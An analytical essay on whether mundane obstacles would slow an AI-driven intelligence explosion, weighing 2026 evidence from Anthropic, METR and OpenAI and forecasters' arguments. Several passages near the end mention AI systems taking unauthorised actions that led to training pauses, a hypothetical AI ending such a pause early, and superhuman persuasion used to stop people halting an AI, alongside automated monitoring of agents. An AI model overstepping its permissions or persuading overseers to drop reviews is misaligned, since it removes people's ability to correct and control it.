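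Some failures to divide work are mundane. If two teams run the same experiment because neither manager told the other, one message would prevent the duplication. Trammell's limit is different because finding better ways to coordinate a million researchers is itself a research problem. Nobody has measured how hard that problem is, and he says the question has barely been studied. He argues only that the limit could matter, and thinks automated research will probably still produce a technological explosion.

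### If every mundane obstacle vanished

Training time would almost certainly still slow a company with no mundane obstacles, at least while its best models needed long runs. Compute for experiments is the most likely of the four limits to stop progress from accelerating. Theory and some data support this, though the data also fit the opposite view. A shortage of data would probably cause delays without changing the overall pattern. Limits on parallel work might not matter at first, but would matter more as the automated workforce grew.

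Hard limits can also reduce the delay from mundane obstacles. During a three-month training run, a company can negotiate the next data licence and complete the paperwork for the next run without delaying anything. Only steps that must happen between two runs, such as approving a finished model before it starts work on its successor, still add time.

A low ceiling on research speed also makes leftover delays matter less. The speed-ups in *AI 2027* imply that nineteen years of human work would take three and a half months, and ten weeks of leftover waiting would add about two-thirds to that. If scarce compute limited the speed-up to 5.7 times, the same work would take about 3.3 years, and the ten weeks would add only about 6%. The "dumb impediments" objection therefore matters most if the hard limits turn out to be weak.

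## What has happened as AI has taken over part of the research?

Nobody has yet seen how scarce chips or unsigned contracts would slow fully automated AI research, but AI companies have automated part of their research, and some have published figures on the results. AI systems have made some individual tasks many times faster, while Anthropic's models are improving perhaps twice as fast as before.

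Partial automation is only indirect evidence about what would follow full automation, because people still do some of the research. The hundred-day project with five days of approvals shrinks to 14.5 days if AI systems do all the research ten times faster. If they do only eighty days of the research at that speed and people do the other fifteen at the old pace, the project takes 28 days. Someone who knows only that total can't tell how many of the 28 days people spent on research that a better model could do, and how many they spent waiting for approvals.

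The gap between fast tasks and slower results doesn't by itself support the "dumb impediments" objection, because it could be caused by mundane obstacles, hard limits, weak judgement about what to research, or a lack of demand for the extra work.

### From faster code to better models at Anthropic

Anthropic has published detailed figures, most of which are its own measurements. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that as of May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have also claimed 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code. Either share is hard to convert into speed because, as Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out, we don't know how much faster engineers become when AI writes a given fraction of their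 code.

Anthropic also gives each new model a program that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

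Anthropic warns that these numbers depend heavily on how much the starting program can be improved, and cautions against reading them as real-world training speed-ups. Engineers have usually already tuned the code for a large training run, so it probably has less room for improvement. The test also omits most of what could delay a project, since Anthropic has chosen the goal in advance and nobody has to approve the result.

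METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November 2026, gives an outside estimate of how fast the models themselves are improving. METR is a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work.

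| What changed at Anthropic | Size of the gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the small training program, April 2026 | 52 times | The starting program |
| Code merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times | 2024 |
| Research staff's estimates of their own output, March 2026 | 4 times (median) | Working without AI |
| Estimates by users of the best internal model, October 2026 | About 12 times (average) | Working without AI |
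| Rate at which the models improve, since October 2025 | 1.9 times | The rate before October 2025 |

METR calculated the 1.9 figure from Anthropic's benchmark scores, and the other figures come from Anthropic or its employees. The figures have different baselines and cover different months, so their ratios would mean little. Still, the models have clearly not improved 52 times as fast, or even eight times as fast.

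### How much more do the researchers get done?

Anthropic thinks the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, argues that the rise still implies that coding agents more than double what a researcher at Anthropic gets done. If, for example, a researcher's output grew with the cube root of the amount of code, all else being equal, eight times the code would mean twice the output.

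Kwa's argument assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. If AI systems write longer programs to do the same job, the true gain is smaller. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

The employees' own estimates are even less reliable. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people in its research teams, who had Mythos Preview at the time. Their median answer was a gain of four times, and Anthropic said it expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the October figure of about twelve times, which comes from informal polls on Slack and from interviews. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the poll answers as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them and because a gain for one person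 isn't the same as a gain for the whole company. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

METR had its own reason to distrust such answers. In a 2025 trial, it asked 16 experienced open-source developers to do some tasks with AI tools and others without them, in projects they knew well. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. That result is now out of date because it concerns the tools of early 2025. In a follow-up published in February 2026, developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range of 38% less to 9% more. The follow-up probably understated the gain, because many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so it missed some of the work where AI helps most.

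Some of the extra work at Anthropic also has little to do with building the next model. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic cites the fixes as an example of work people wouldn't have done otherwise, so they didn't save anyone four years. Low demand for the work explains part of the gap here, although fewer errors should mean fewer delays later.

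### How much faster do the models improve?

METR's estimate of 1.9 uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Its 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny, other ways of analysing the data gave results between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

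The benchmarks favour tasks whose answers are easy to check, so the index may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, as Infobae notes, which would make any later rate look fast. The capabilities that matter for AI research are also increasingly hard to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from two weeks after the report.

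METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace from 1 to about 1.7, out of the total rise to 1.9. METR is confident that Anthropic didn't get the acceleration by increasing its training compute faster.

That is close to what Anthropic had already claimed. Its public report in August described a significant gain in research speed from AI, but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. Anthropic also published documents with two later models, one putting the speed-up at 1.5 or more and the other at 1.7. METR's 1.9 is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hasn't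 released.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a post in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defends the removals but accepts that they make the findings harder to verify. He agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to tell exactly how much.

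Even so, the report is some evidence against the view that leftover work would absorb most of the gains. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt, who expects very fast progress after full automation, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. thezvi thinks a naive extrapolation from METR's figures puts AI systems that build their own successors less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes that the remaining human work will be as easy to automate as the work already automated.

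### What absorbs the rest of the gain?

By these estimates, researchers produced four or twelve times as much, but the models improved only about 1.7 times as fast because of AI. Exaggeration probably explains much of the difference. Anthropic also names two bottlenecks it has met in practice.

One obstacle is code review. As engineers merged more code, their colleagues couldn't read it quickly enough. By the usual test this is a mundane obstacle, since enough competent reviewers would clear it without a new idea. Anthropic has added an automated Claude reviewer that reads every proposed change before it merges. When the company tried the reviewer on old code, it caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website. That is a useful gain, because existing checks had missed those bugs, but about two-thirds would still have got through.

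Anthropic also automates most of its other checks. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that monitoring software examines every action before an agent can carry it out, usually within seconds, and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A separate system flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and people see about fifty of the most serious. Checking that many agents by hand would have greatly slowed the work, and Anthropic avoided that delay by accepting much less direct human oversight.

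The other bottleneck is that employees who work with Claude now propose far more projects, tools and simulations than Anthropic can pursue. Anthropic doesn't say what limits its capacity. It could be a shortage of chips to test the ideas on, which would be a hard limit, or a shortage of managers' time to read the proposals, which would be a mundane obstacle. Weak judgement makes either problem worse, because a company that can't tell good ideas from bad ones has to try more of them.

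METR also looked for obstacles and saw no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. It isn't confident about this, because its understanding changed several times during the eleven weeks. The finding also concerns only what could block future progress, and a delay of a few days in every project could reduce the gains without blocking anything.

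### Judgement about what to try next

Anthropic has tested whether Claude makes good research decisions, using real sessions between its researchers and Claude. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025.

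Those moments make the models look better than they are, because the researchers had chosen badly in all of them. Anthropic ran the same comparison on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models' weak judgement is therefore a plausible reason why faster experiments haven't led to equally fast progress, and a better model could fix it.

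In another experiment, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which is roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

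The agents' result then failed to transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. More attention or authority couldn't have fixed this. When small experiments don't predict what happens in large models, a company has to run large experiments, which need scarce chips. The gap between the solved task and a usable result came from a hard limit on chips and the unsolved problem of predicting large models from small experiments, so it could have arisen without any mundane obstacle.

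Since September 2026, Anthropic has also published an R&D Automation Index, which rates how much of its AI research and development Claude performs, on an Epoch AI scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude at least does large portions under close direction. It isn't fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

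The index describes who does the work but not how fast it gets done, so a task that Claude leads could still wait three days for its supervisor to look at it. Anthropic had its own models produce the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the field has no standard method for measuring this, and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work has its own risks.

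### OpenAI's "research intern"

OpenAI made a similar claim in the same month. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that does clearly specified research tasks that people assign and direct, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, and high-level planning accounts for very little of what the agents write.

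By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains, this measures how much work OpenAI hands to its agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent may spend an hour on something a person would finish in ten minutes, or the other way round.

The agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, but in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to intervene at least once. Clark argues that many of an AI researcher's tasks break down into pieces that take a person a few hours, which would make them suitable for current models. OpenAI's figures suggest people still have to steer much of this work.

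OpenAI doesn't report why the researchers intervened. An intervention could be correcting a bad experimental design, which makes up for the agent's weak judgement, or giving the agent permission to open a dataset, which clears a mundane obstacle. Counting interventions by cause would test the objection far better than the total does.

OpenAI's evidence on faults favours the usual reply to the objection. Several of its teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments wouldn't run. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions because coding agents had become good at solving such problems. Researchers also posted fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI found no sign that they were asking in another human-run channel instead. Anthropic reports a similar case, in which a routine upgrade crashed tens of thousands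 of training jobs. Claude found the faulty setting and confirmed a fix in about two hours, which would normally have taken a person two or three days. These are company anecdotes, but they describe mundane obstacles that AI systems have started to clear before research is fully automated.

OpenAI has published a measurement of how a permission obstacle affected its research. On 7 August 2026, it restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research environments after early signs that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used by Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training work OpenAI analysed. Researchers used much of the freed capacity for other models, which made up for about 85% of the fall. The replacement work may still have been less valuable, since researchers presumably had reasons for choosing Astra first.

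Researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. The company's computing power had grown too, so the increase can't all be due to the agents. OpenAI says compute limits progress and may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

### More code, but fewer extra products

The same pattern appears in software generally. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, while software releases rose by only 30%.

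Some of that difference could come from mundane obstacles, because a team has to test and approve a new version before releasing it. But downloads didn't rise to match the extra coding either, which points to low demand. Developers can write programs that few people want or polish ones that are already good enough. An AI company has less of this problem in its core research, because it wants almost any improvement to its next model. The gap between code and releases is therefore a poor guide to how much of the gain an AI company would lose.

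He and colleagues studied 802 developers and report a 2.09-fold increase in pull requests, which are proposals to change a program's code. That increase is larger than the 30% rise in releases, but pull requests come at an earlier stage of the work. A developer can double the number of pull requests by splitting each change in two, and a pull request that waits a month for a reviewer counts as much as one that goes into use the same day.

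### Two attempts at whole projects

A whole project is a harder test than a single task, because someone also has to decide what is worth doing and when the work is good enough. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results.

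The agents got through the practical work, so mundane obstacles probably don't explain the rejections, and weak research judgement fits better. But two cases are too few to estimate how often agents would fail, and the original authors may have judged other answers to their own questions especially strictly.

Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, a set of tools for running JavaScript programs, comes closer to the pattern the objection describes. A port is a version of existing software rewritten for a different language or system. This one took 11 days, but work remained before Bun could release a stable version based on it. The old program already defines what the port should do, so porting requires much less research judgement than answering an open scientific question.

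After a port, the remaining work is usually to find differences between the old and new versions. AI systems could find many of these by running tests. Others appear only when people use the software in ways that the tests didn't cover, and waiting for that to happen is a hard limit. If a maintainer has the evidence but hasn't had time to approve the release, that delay is a mundane obstacle. The 11 days therefore measure how quickly someone can produce the code, and are a poor estimate of how long users must wait for it. Researchers at an AI company don't always have to wait that long, because they can use an internal tool before it's fit for the public.

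### Has progress sped up enough for a feedback loop?

Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises Naam's argument that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research. Naam also expects each gain in AI capability to speed up research by less than the last, and further acceleration to require exponentially more computing power and money. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress costs more. They estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

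None of this depends on mundane obstacles, so Naam may be right that today's gains are too weak to sustain a feedback loop, even if the "dumb impediments" objection is wrong about the reason.

Naam also argued in September that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, had judged that AI made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. METR's report is evidence against both, although much of the difference comes from models the public can't use. thezvi concedes that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump at Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress.

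Dwarkesh expects a more sudden change. Noahpinion quotes him on mathematics, where AI models went from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving a famous open problem in 2026. He thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that models are best at, because a persistent and very capable system can work through many easy improvements that people haven't got round to. If he is right, the modest speed-ups of 2026 would be a poor guide to the next few years. The comparison works better for improvements that a model can test with little compute than for those that need weeks of full-scale training.

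## Would superhuman systems clear the remaining obstacles quickly?

The evidence from 2026 comes from companies where people still do part of the research. The usual reply to premise 3 is a prediction that, once people no longer do any of it, superhuman systems would clear leftover obstacles as fast as they do research.

### The case for rapid clearing

Many mundane obstacles last only because nobody has time to fix them. Suppose an AI company knows of 500 faults in its research software, and each would take an engineer sixteen hours to fix. Twenty engineers would need fifty working days. If the company assigned a separate AI system to each fault, and each system worked fifty times as fast as a person, the work would take about twenty minutes, plus the time needed to run the tests.

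Copying also helps when a single person holds everyone up. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay from the GPT-4 era, points out that a project often has to wait for the one member who understands some part of it. If that member is an AI system, the company can copy it along with its memories.

A company has more reason to remove delays as its research speeds up, because each week of delay loses it more progress. If its research had sped up 25-fold, it would readily pay for a second law firm, a reviewer on call at night and spare machines it might never use.

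Scott Alexander argues that AI can do its own integration work. On Astral Codex Ten, he adds that the AI could plan how to train a customer's human employees to use it. An AI company adopting its own new model has an easier job than most customers, since earlier models wrote much of the software the new one has to work with.

### A slow company and a fast one

The most developed argument for a large speed-up is a thought experiment, mainly by Ryan Greenblatt with help from Eli Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. It compares three imaginary companies with the same total computing power but very different amounts of labour. An H100-year is one year of running an H100, an Nvidia chip for AI.

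| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | The median at a leading AI company | Like today's leading companies after rapid hiring | The world's 100 best |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

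NormalCorp represents a future AI company with human staff, and AutomatedCorp represents the same company after full automation. AutomatedCorp's fifty years represent one calendar year in which its AI researchers work fifty times as fast as people.

Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year, or five weeks, to match everything SlowCorp achieves. The change from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as big as the change from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so he expects AutomatedCorp to make progress at least ten times faster than NormalCorp, and his best guess is twenty. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be hopeless but AutomatedCorp would barely beat NormalCorp has to explain why extra labour stops helping at roughly the amount companies have now.

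One possible explanation is that large teams duplicate work. Greenblatt allows for this by making SlowCorp's staff only five times smaller than NormalCorp's, while AutomatedCorp's is fifty times larger. Greenblatt in effect assumes that progress scales with the number of staff raised to the power 0.7 between SlowCorp and NormalCorp and 0.3 between NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp, so each step changes the pace about threefold.

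Companies also already balance staff against computing power, so greatly increasing only one of them may help much less than an equally large cut would hurt. Similarly, a wheat farmer who loses 99% of the water loses most of the crop, but a hundred times as much water wouldn't help much. Greenblatt doubts that this matters much, because the computing power used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in about twelve years and researchers kept finding uses for it.

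A commenter replied that researchers had those years to adapt, while SlowCorp would suddenly have 625,000 chips per researcher and no methods for using them. If AI research had always had so few people, companies would have automated more of their experiments and found ways to finish large training runs in a day. The commenter still expected slower progress in such a world than in ours, but couldn't say how much slower. So some of SlowCorp's weakness comes from the sudden change, and that part is no reason to expect a matching gain at AutomatedCorp. Another commenter thought a tenfold speed-up more likely than a twentyfold one, since a thousand research groups might reach the same twenty insights fifty times each.

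### Do the objections apply more to AI systems than to people?

In another exchange below *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a sceptic asked how a large population of AI agents would explore widely enough and discover possibilities that none of them had considered. A respondent asked why these problems should hinder AI systems more than human researchers, who face them too. AI systems as good as the best humans might cope better, because they could reproduce results more easily, coordinate more closely and run experiments on their own methods.

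The sceptic thought superhuman systems might still be slow to clear the remaining obstacles, because current training methods only weakly develop an ability people are good at, looking at a problem in a new way. If the need for new perspectives already limits the pace of research, doing everything else faster won't help much. The other side partly agreed, saying that the first systems to automate research fully might make up for a lack of flexibility with speed and knowledge, and that problems requiring a new perspective would then slow them more than they slow people.

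Some mundane obstacles, such as bugs, give an AI system no special trouble, but a fast worker loses more work to a fixed wait than a slow one does. If a contract takes two weeks and a team can do nothing else meanwhile, a human team loses two weeks of work, while a team that works fifty times as fast loses what the human team would do in almost two years.

One commenter pointed out that this is easy to miss in the thought experiment. For a fair comparison, readers have to imagine everything outside SlowCorp, including deliveries of parts, happening fifty times faster than usual, and everything outside AutomatedCorp happening fifty times slower. During AutomatedCorp's fifty years, a supplier who normally delivers in two weeks would take nearly two years. Many readers probably forget this adjustment, so they may find AutomatedCorp's advantage more obvious than it is.

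The answer in the discussion was that deliveries and newly collected data matter little to a year of AI progress, and that a prepared company could go a year without them. This is convincing for equipment and web data, which a company can get in advance. But a company can't get approval for a new model in advance, because nobody can review the model before it exists.

Greenblatt also deliberately leaves out some obstacles. He thinks a more than twentyfold speed-up would bring at least three years' worth of AI progress within a year, but a footnote limits this to a company going "full steam ahead without external blockers". The thought experiment is useful evidence about what more and faster labour can do, but it excludes many of the delays the objection is about.

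### Would the help arrive in time?

The obstacles stand between automated AI research and systems better than the best humans across most kinds of work. If clearing them quickly takes systems that good, the company still trying to build those systems won't have their help. Alexander writes that AI's ability to do its own integration work outweighs other considerations "once AI reaches superintelligence", which would be too late to help build such systems.

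But removing a mundane obstacle doesn't take superhuman skill. A competent person with authority and enough time could do it, so an AI system only needs to be about as good as that person. Many such systems could clear any backlog that divides into separate tasks, such as a thousand contracts that each need a careful reading. But they couldn't shorten a single wait, because a million copies would wait as long as one for a supplier to answer an email. Second Thoughts gives the example of a customer-support agent, who can't get through a conversation faster than the customer does.

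NormalCorp might not be able to run so many AI researchers at first. Greenblatt's 200,000 fast researchers would occupy about a fifth of its chips, but he notes that the first systems able to do the work may need far more computation per task. The company could then run only a smaller, slower workforce until the computation per task fell, which he expects to happen quickly. Meanwhile, research and paperwork would compete for the same systems, though not for long, because reading a contract probably takes very little computing power compared with a large experiment.

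Uneven abilities could be a bigger problem. In the discussion of the slow corporations, one suggested weakness of early automated researchers was that they might be worse than people at noticing patterns. If Salvatier is right that practical snags are hard mainly because people don't notice them, these systems could miss obstacles they could easily remove. They might spend a day perfecting a training program without realising that the data licence had expired. The company's human staff could catch such mistakes, but only at human speed.

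The timing of recurring delays gives the reply some support. In the earlier example, where each generation takes half as long as the one before, a recurring one-month delay didn't exceed the research time until the fifth generation. By then, the company would have systems four generations better than the ones it started with, and these might be able to shorten the delay. But the company would have to get through a one-off delay at the start with the systems it already has.

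### Would research skill carry over to other work?

Leftover obstacles often require skills that AI research doesn't, such as negotiating with a data owner or arranging a complicated delivery. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that AI systems won't acquire such skills just by getting better at AI research.

Reed starts by arguing that AI systems become good at what they have practised. Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, says an engineer spends a week on each one to fix a single failure in a leading model. Reed takes this as a sign that abilities don't spread easily from one task to another, because otherwise companies wouldn't need to fix failures one at a time.

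Practice requires the right kind of data, which Reed thinks doesn't exist for most jobs. Programmers have left behind their code, but negotiators have left mostly advice about negotiating. He compares training a model on such advice to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

Reed considers three ways around this. Systems could learn from fewer examples, but that doesn't help when there are none. They could practise in simulations, but then they couldn't tell whether they were getting better at the real task. He points to SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, where software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. A simulation also can't include preferences that customers or negotiating partners reveal only through their choices. Finally, systems could learn on the job, but Reed doubts that developers could tell good methods for this from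 bad ones without a varied set of real problems to test them on.

The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. On this view, an isolated company would raise its test scores without gaining the abilities the tests are supposed to measure.

Reed disputes the idea that automated research would soon lead to superintelligence in every field. He doubts, for example, that it would produce a cure for Alzheimer's or a system able to manage a Fortune 500 company. His argument is weaker for mundane obstacles, which take only ordinary competence to clear. Much of that work is also text, and Reed accepts that models do best where the text is the task itself. Models should therefore be better at checking the clauses of a licence agreement than at persuading the owner to lower the price.

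An AI company can also keep its lawyers and buyers and have AI systems do their reading and drafting. The company's own contracts, schedules and reviews would give the systems some practice on real work, although no company signs enough data licences for a model to learn from them the way it learns from code.

Reed warns readers that he makes bombastic claims, often flippantly, and he calls part of his case a guess. He also allows that training on one task may help with others more than he thinks, and Davidson expects learning methods developed on computer tasks to help in this way. But even if Reed is only partly right, AI systems will be slowest to master work that leaves few records and whose success depends on other people's judgement, which often includes getting approvals.

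### Who is allowed to clear them?

A permission obstacle ends when somebody with authority makes a decision, and even a superhuman AI system can only shorten the work that leads up to it. Suppose a security review takes ten working days, nine for tests and paperwork and one for people to read the results and decide. If AI systems cut the nine days to an hour, the whole review still takes just over a day. Shortening it further would require the reviewers to decide faster or let someone else decide.

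A company could let AI systems make some of these decisions, which is sensible for small purchases, where a mistake costs little. But some reviews exist to restrain the same AI systems that would be making the decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in the summer of 2026 because their AI systems had taken unauthorised actions. If one of those systems had found a way to end the pause early, that would have been another unauthorised action.

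An AI system might instead talk people into agreeing. Alexander thinks AI could become superhuman at persuasion before it is superhuman at everything else, and could then convince people not to stop it. He considers this the easiest way for humanity to lose any plausible chance of stopping a hostile AI. A system that persuasive could presumably get a training run approved the same day. The reply would then be right that the delay would be short, but the review would no longer protect people as intended.

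More reassuringly, reviewers learn from experience. Alexander calls regulation a very strong argument for expecting AI to spread slowly through the economy, but notes that regulation has delayed even the self-driving taxi company Waymo by only about five years. Some uses of AI need no government approval, and he expects success in those to persuade the regulators of other uses. Executives might behave similarly. If ten approvals in a row cause no trouble, they will probably spend less time on the eleventh.

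This works when reviewers are cautious mainly because the technology is unfamiliar, but not when new models keep giving them new reasons for caution, as happened in the summer of 2026. Five years may be quick for a change in transport, but it is longer than many forecasts allow for the whole path from automated research to superhuman systems.

### Does friction add up?

Losses too small to stop a project could still weaken the feedback loop if they occur in every generation. In his essay *Lossy self-improvement* on Interconnects, Nathan Lambert predicts that AI progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight. He writes that an explosion requires models that keep building better models, improvements that keep getting bigger, and no loss of efficiency. He thinks friction will undermine all three.

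An example with invented numbers shows when that would matter. Suppose that, without friction, each generation of AI systems would improve its successor by 20% more than it was improved. After ten generations, the improvements would be about six times as large as at the start. If friction cuts each improvement by a tenth, the growth factor per generation falls from 1.2 to 1.08, and the improvements only about double over the same ten generations. If the factor without friction was 1.05, the same friction lowers it to 0.945, so the improvements shrink with each generation. A modest loss can therefore end the acceleration if the loop was only just strong enough to sustain it.

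Lambert thinks one source of loss is that AI agents are good at improving a single score, whereas a leading model has to do well on many measures at once. For example, a model that predicts text more accurately isn't always more useful. He estimates that in the later stages of training, more than 90% of the challenge lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance. He also remembers the excitement about AutoML, a field that tried to automate model design, during his doctorate from 2017 to 2022, but AutoML never changed his job.

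Lambert thinks the biggest problem is that additional agents soon become hard to use. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but few people get more out of thirty or forty, and hardly anyone could think of 300 tasks to give them every day. He expects AI systems to have the same problem when they direct other agents, especially because copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions.

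Very little of this friction is mundane. Balancing many measures takes judgement, and a shortage of different ideas limits how many researchers can usefully work at once. Competition for resources inside the company comes closest to a mundane obstacle, but Lambert considers it minor. His essay therefore supports the case for slow progress in general more than it supports the "dumb impediments" objection.

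A reader of Interconnects asked whether the friction is fixed or "just today's bottleneck". Some of it looks temporary. Human supervisors struggle to think up 300 tasks a day, but fully automated research wouldn't depend on them to assign the work. Some work would still be duplicated, but a participant in the slow-corporations discussion calculated that this needn't be crippling. Even if progress grew only as the number of workers raised to the power 0.4, about the harshest penalty this participant had heard of, fifty times as many workers would help as much as making every worker five times as fast.

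Lambert wrote in March 2026, before METR estimated that AI had sped up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7. Losses hadn't cancelled the benefits at that company. But a single speedup of that size fits both steady and accelerating progress, so it doesn't settle whether he is right about the trend.

### Where the reply succeeds

The reply is strongest for faults. AI systems had already taken over much of this work by the autumn of 2026, and Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a reason to expect more. It predicts that by the end of 2026, AI systems will succeed about half the time at software-engineering tasks that would take a person years or decades, if the tasks need little originality and the results are easy to check. For a 90% success rate, the tasks would have to take a person closer to hours or days.

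Many fixes are easy to check because a job that used to crash now runs. Occasional arithmetic errors are harder to check for, and in one case ByteDance needed over eight hours of testing to trace them. An AI system could design a better test, but it would still have to wait while the suspect machines ran it.

Coordination should get much easier too. AI systems representing different teams could reallocate a shared cluster every few minutes, and each could read every other team's plans before starting an experiment. People would probably still set the total budget, but they could avoid most of the delay this causes by agreeing on a budget for several generations in advance.

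When a task requires physical handling, AI systems can do everything else. They can predict which parts will fail, order replacements early and tell a technician exactly where to go. Spare machines already keep most repairs from delaying a training run, so good planning may be enough for a software intelligence explosion, unless the company has to install a new cluster.

The reply is weakest for obstacles that require human permission. AI systems can prepare evidence and answer reviewers' questions, but people still have to make the decisions unless they choose to give up that role. A company with fully automated research might fix thousands of faults a day and still have to wait for a few human decisions in each generation of models. If those decisions took a day in total, they would allow up to 365 generations a year and would rarely be the bottleneck. But if reviewers insisted on watching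 each new model in use for several weeks, more AI labour would not shorten the wait.

### How long do forecasters expect it to take?

Published forecasts use different start and end points, so their numbers aren't directly comparable.

| Forecaster | From | To | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander, June 2026 | AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 25% under 1 year, 50% under 4, 75% under 10 |
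| Alexander, June 2026 | The same | AI that could advance technology by a century in one year, given labs and factories | 25% under 2 years, 50% under 10, 75% under 50 |
| Lifland, December 2025 | AI that can do all of an AI company's coding | AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | 30% under 1 year, 60% under 3 |

Alexander's odds start from what he calls AGI (artificial general intelligence), which isn't the same as automated AI research, so we can't directly apply them to the path from automated research to superhuman systems. An AI system could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs while AI research was still among the other 10%. Automated research could also come first, since AI companies are working so hard on it, and then help produce Alexander's AGI.

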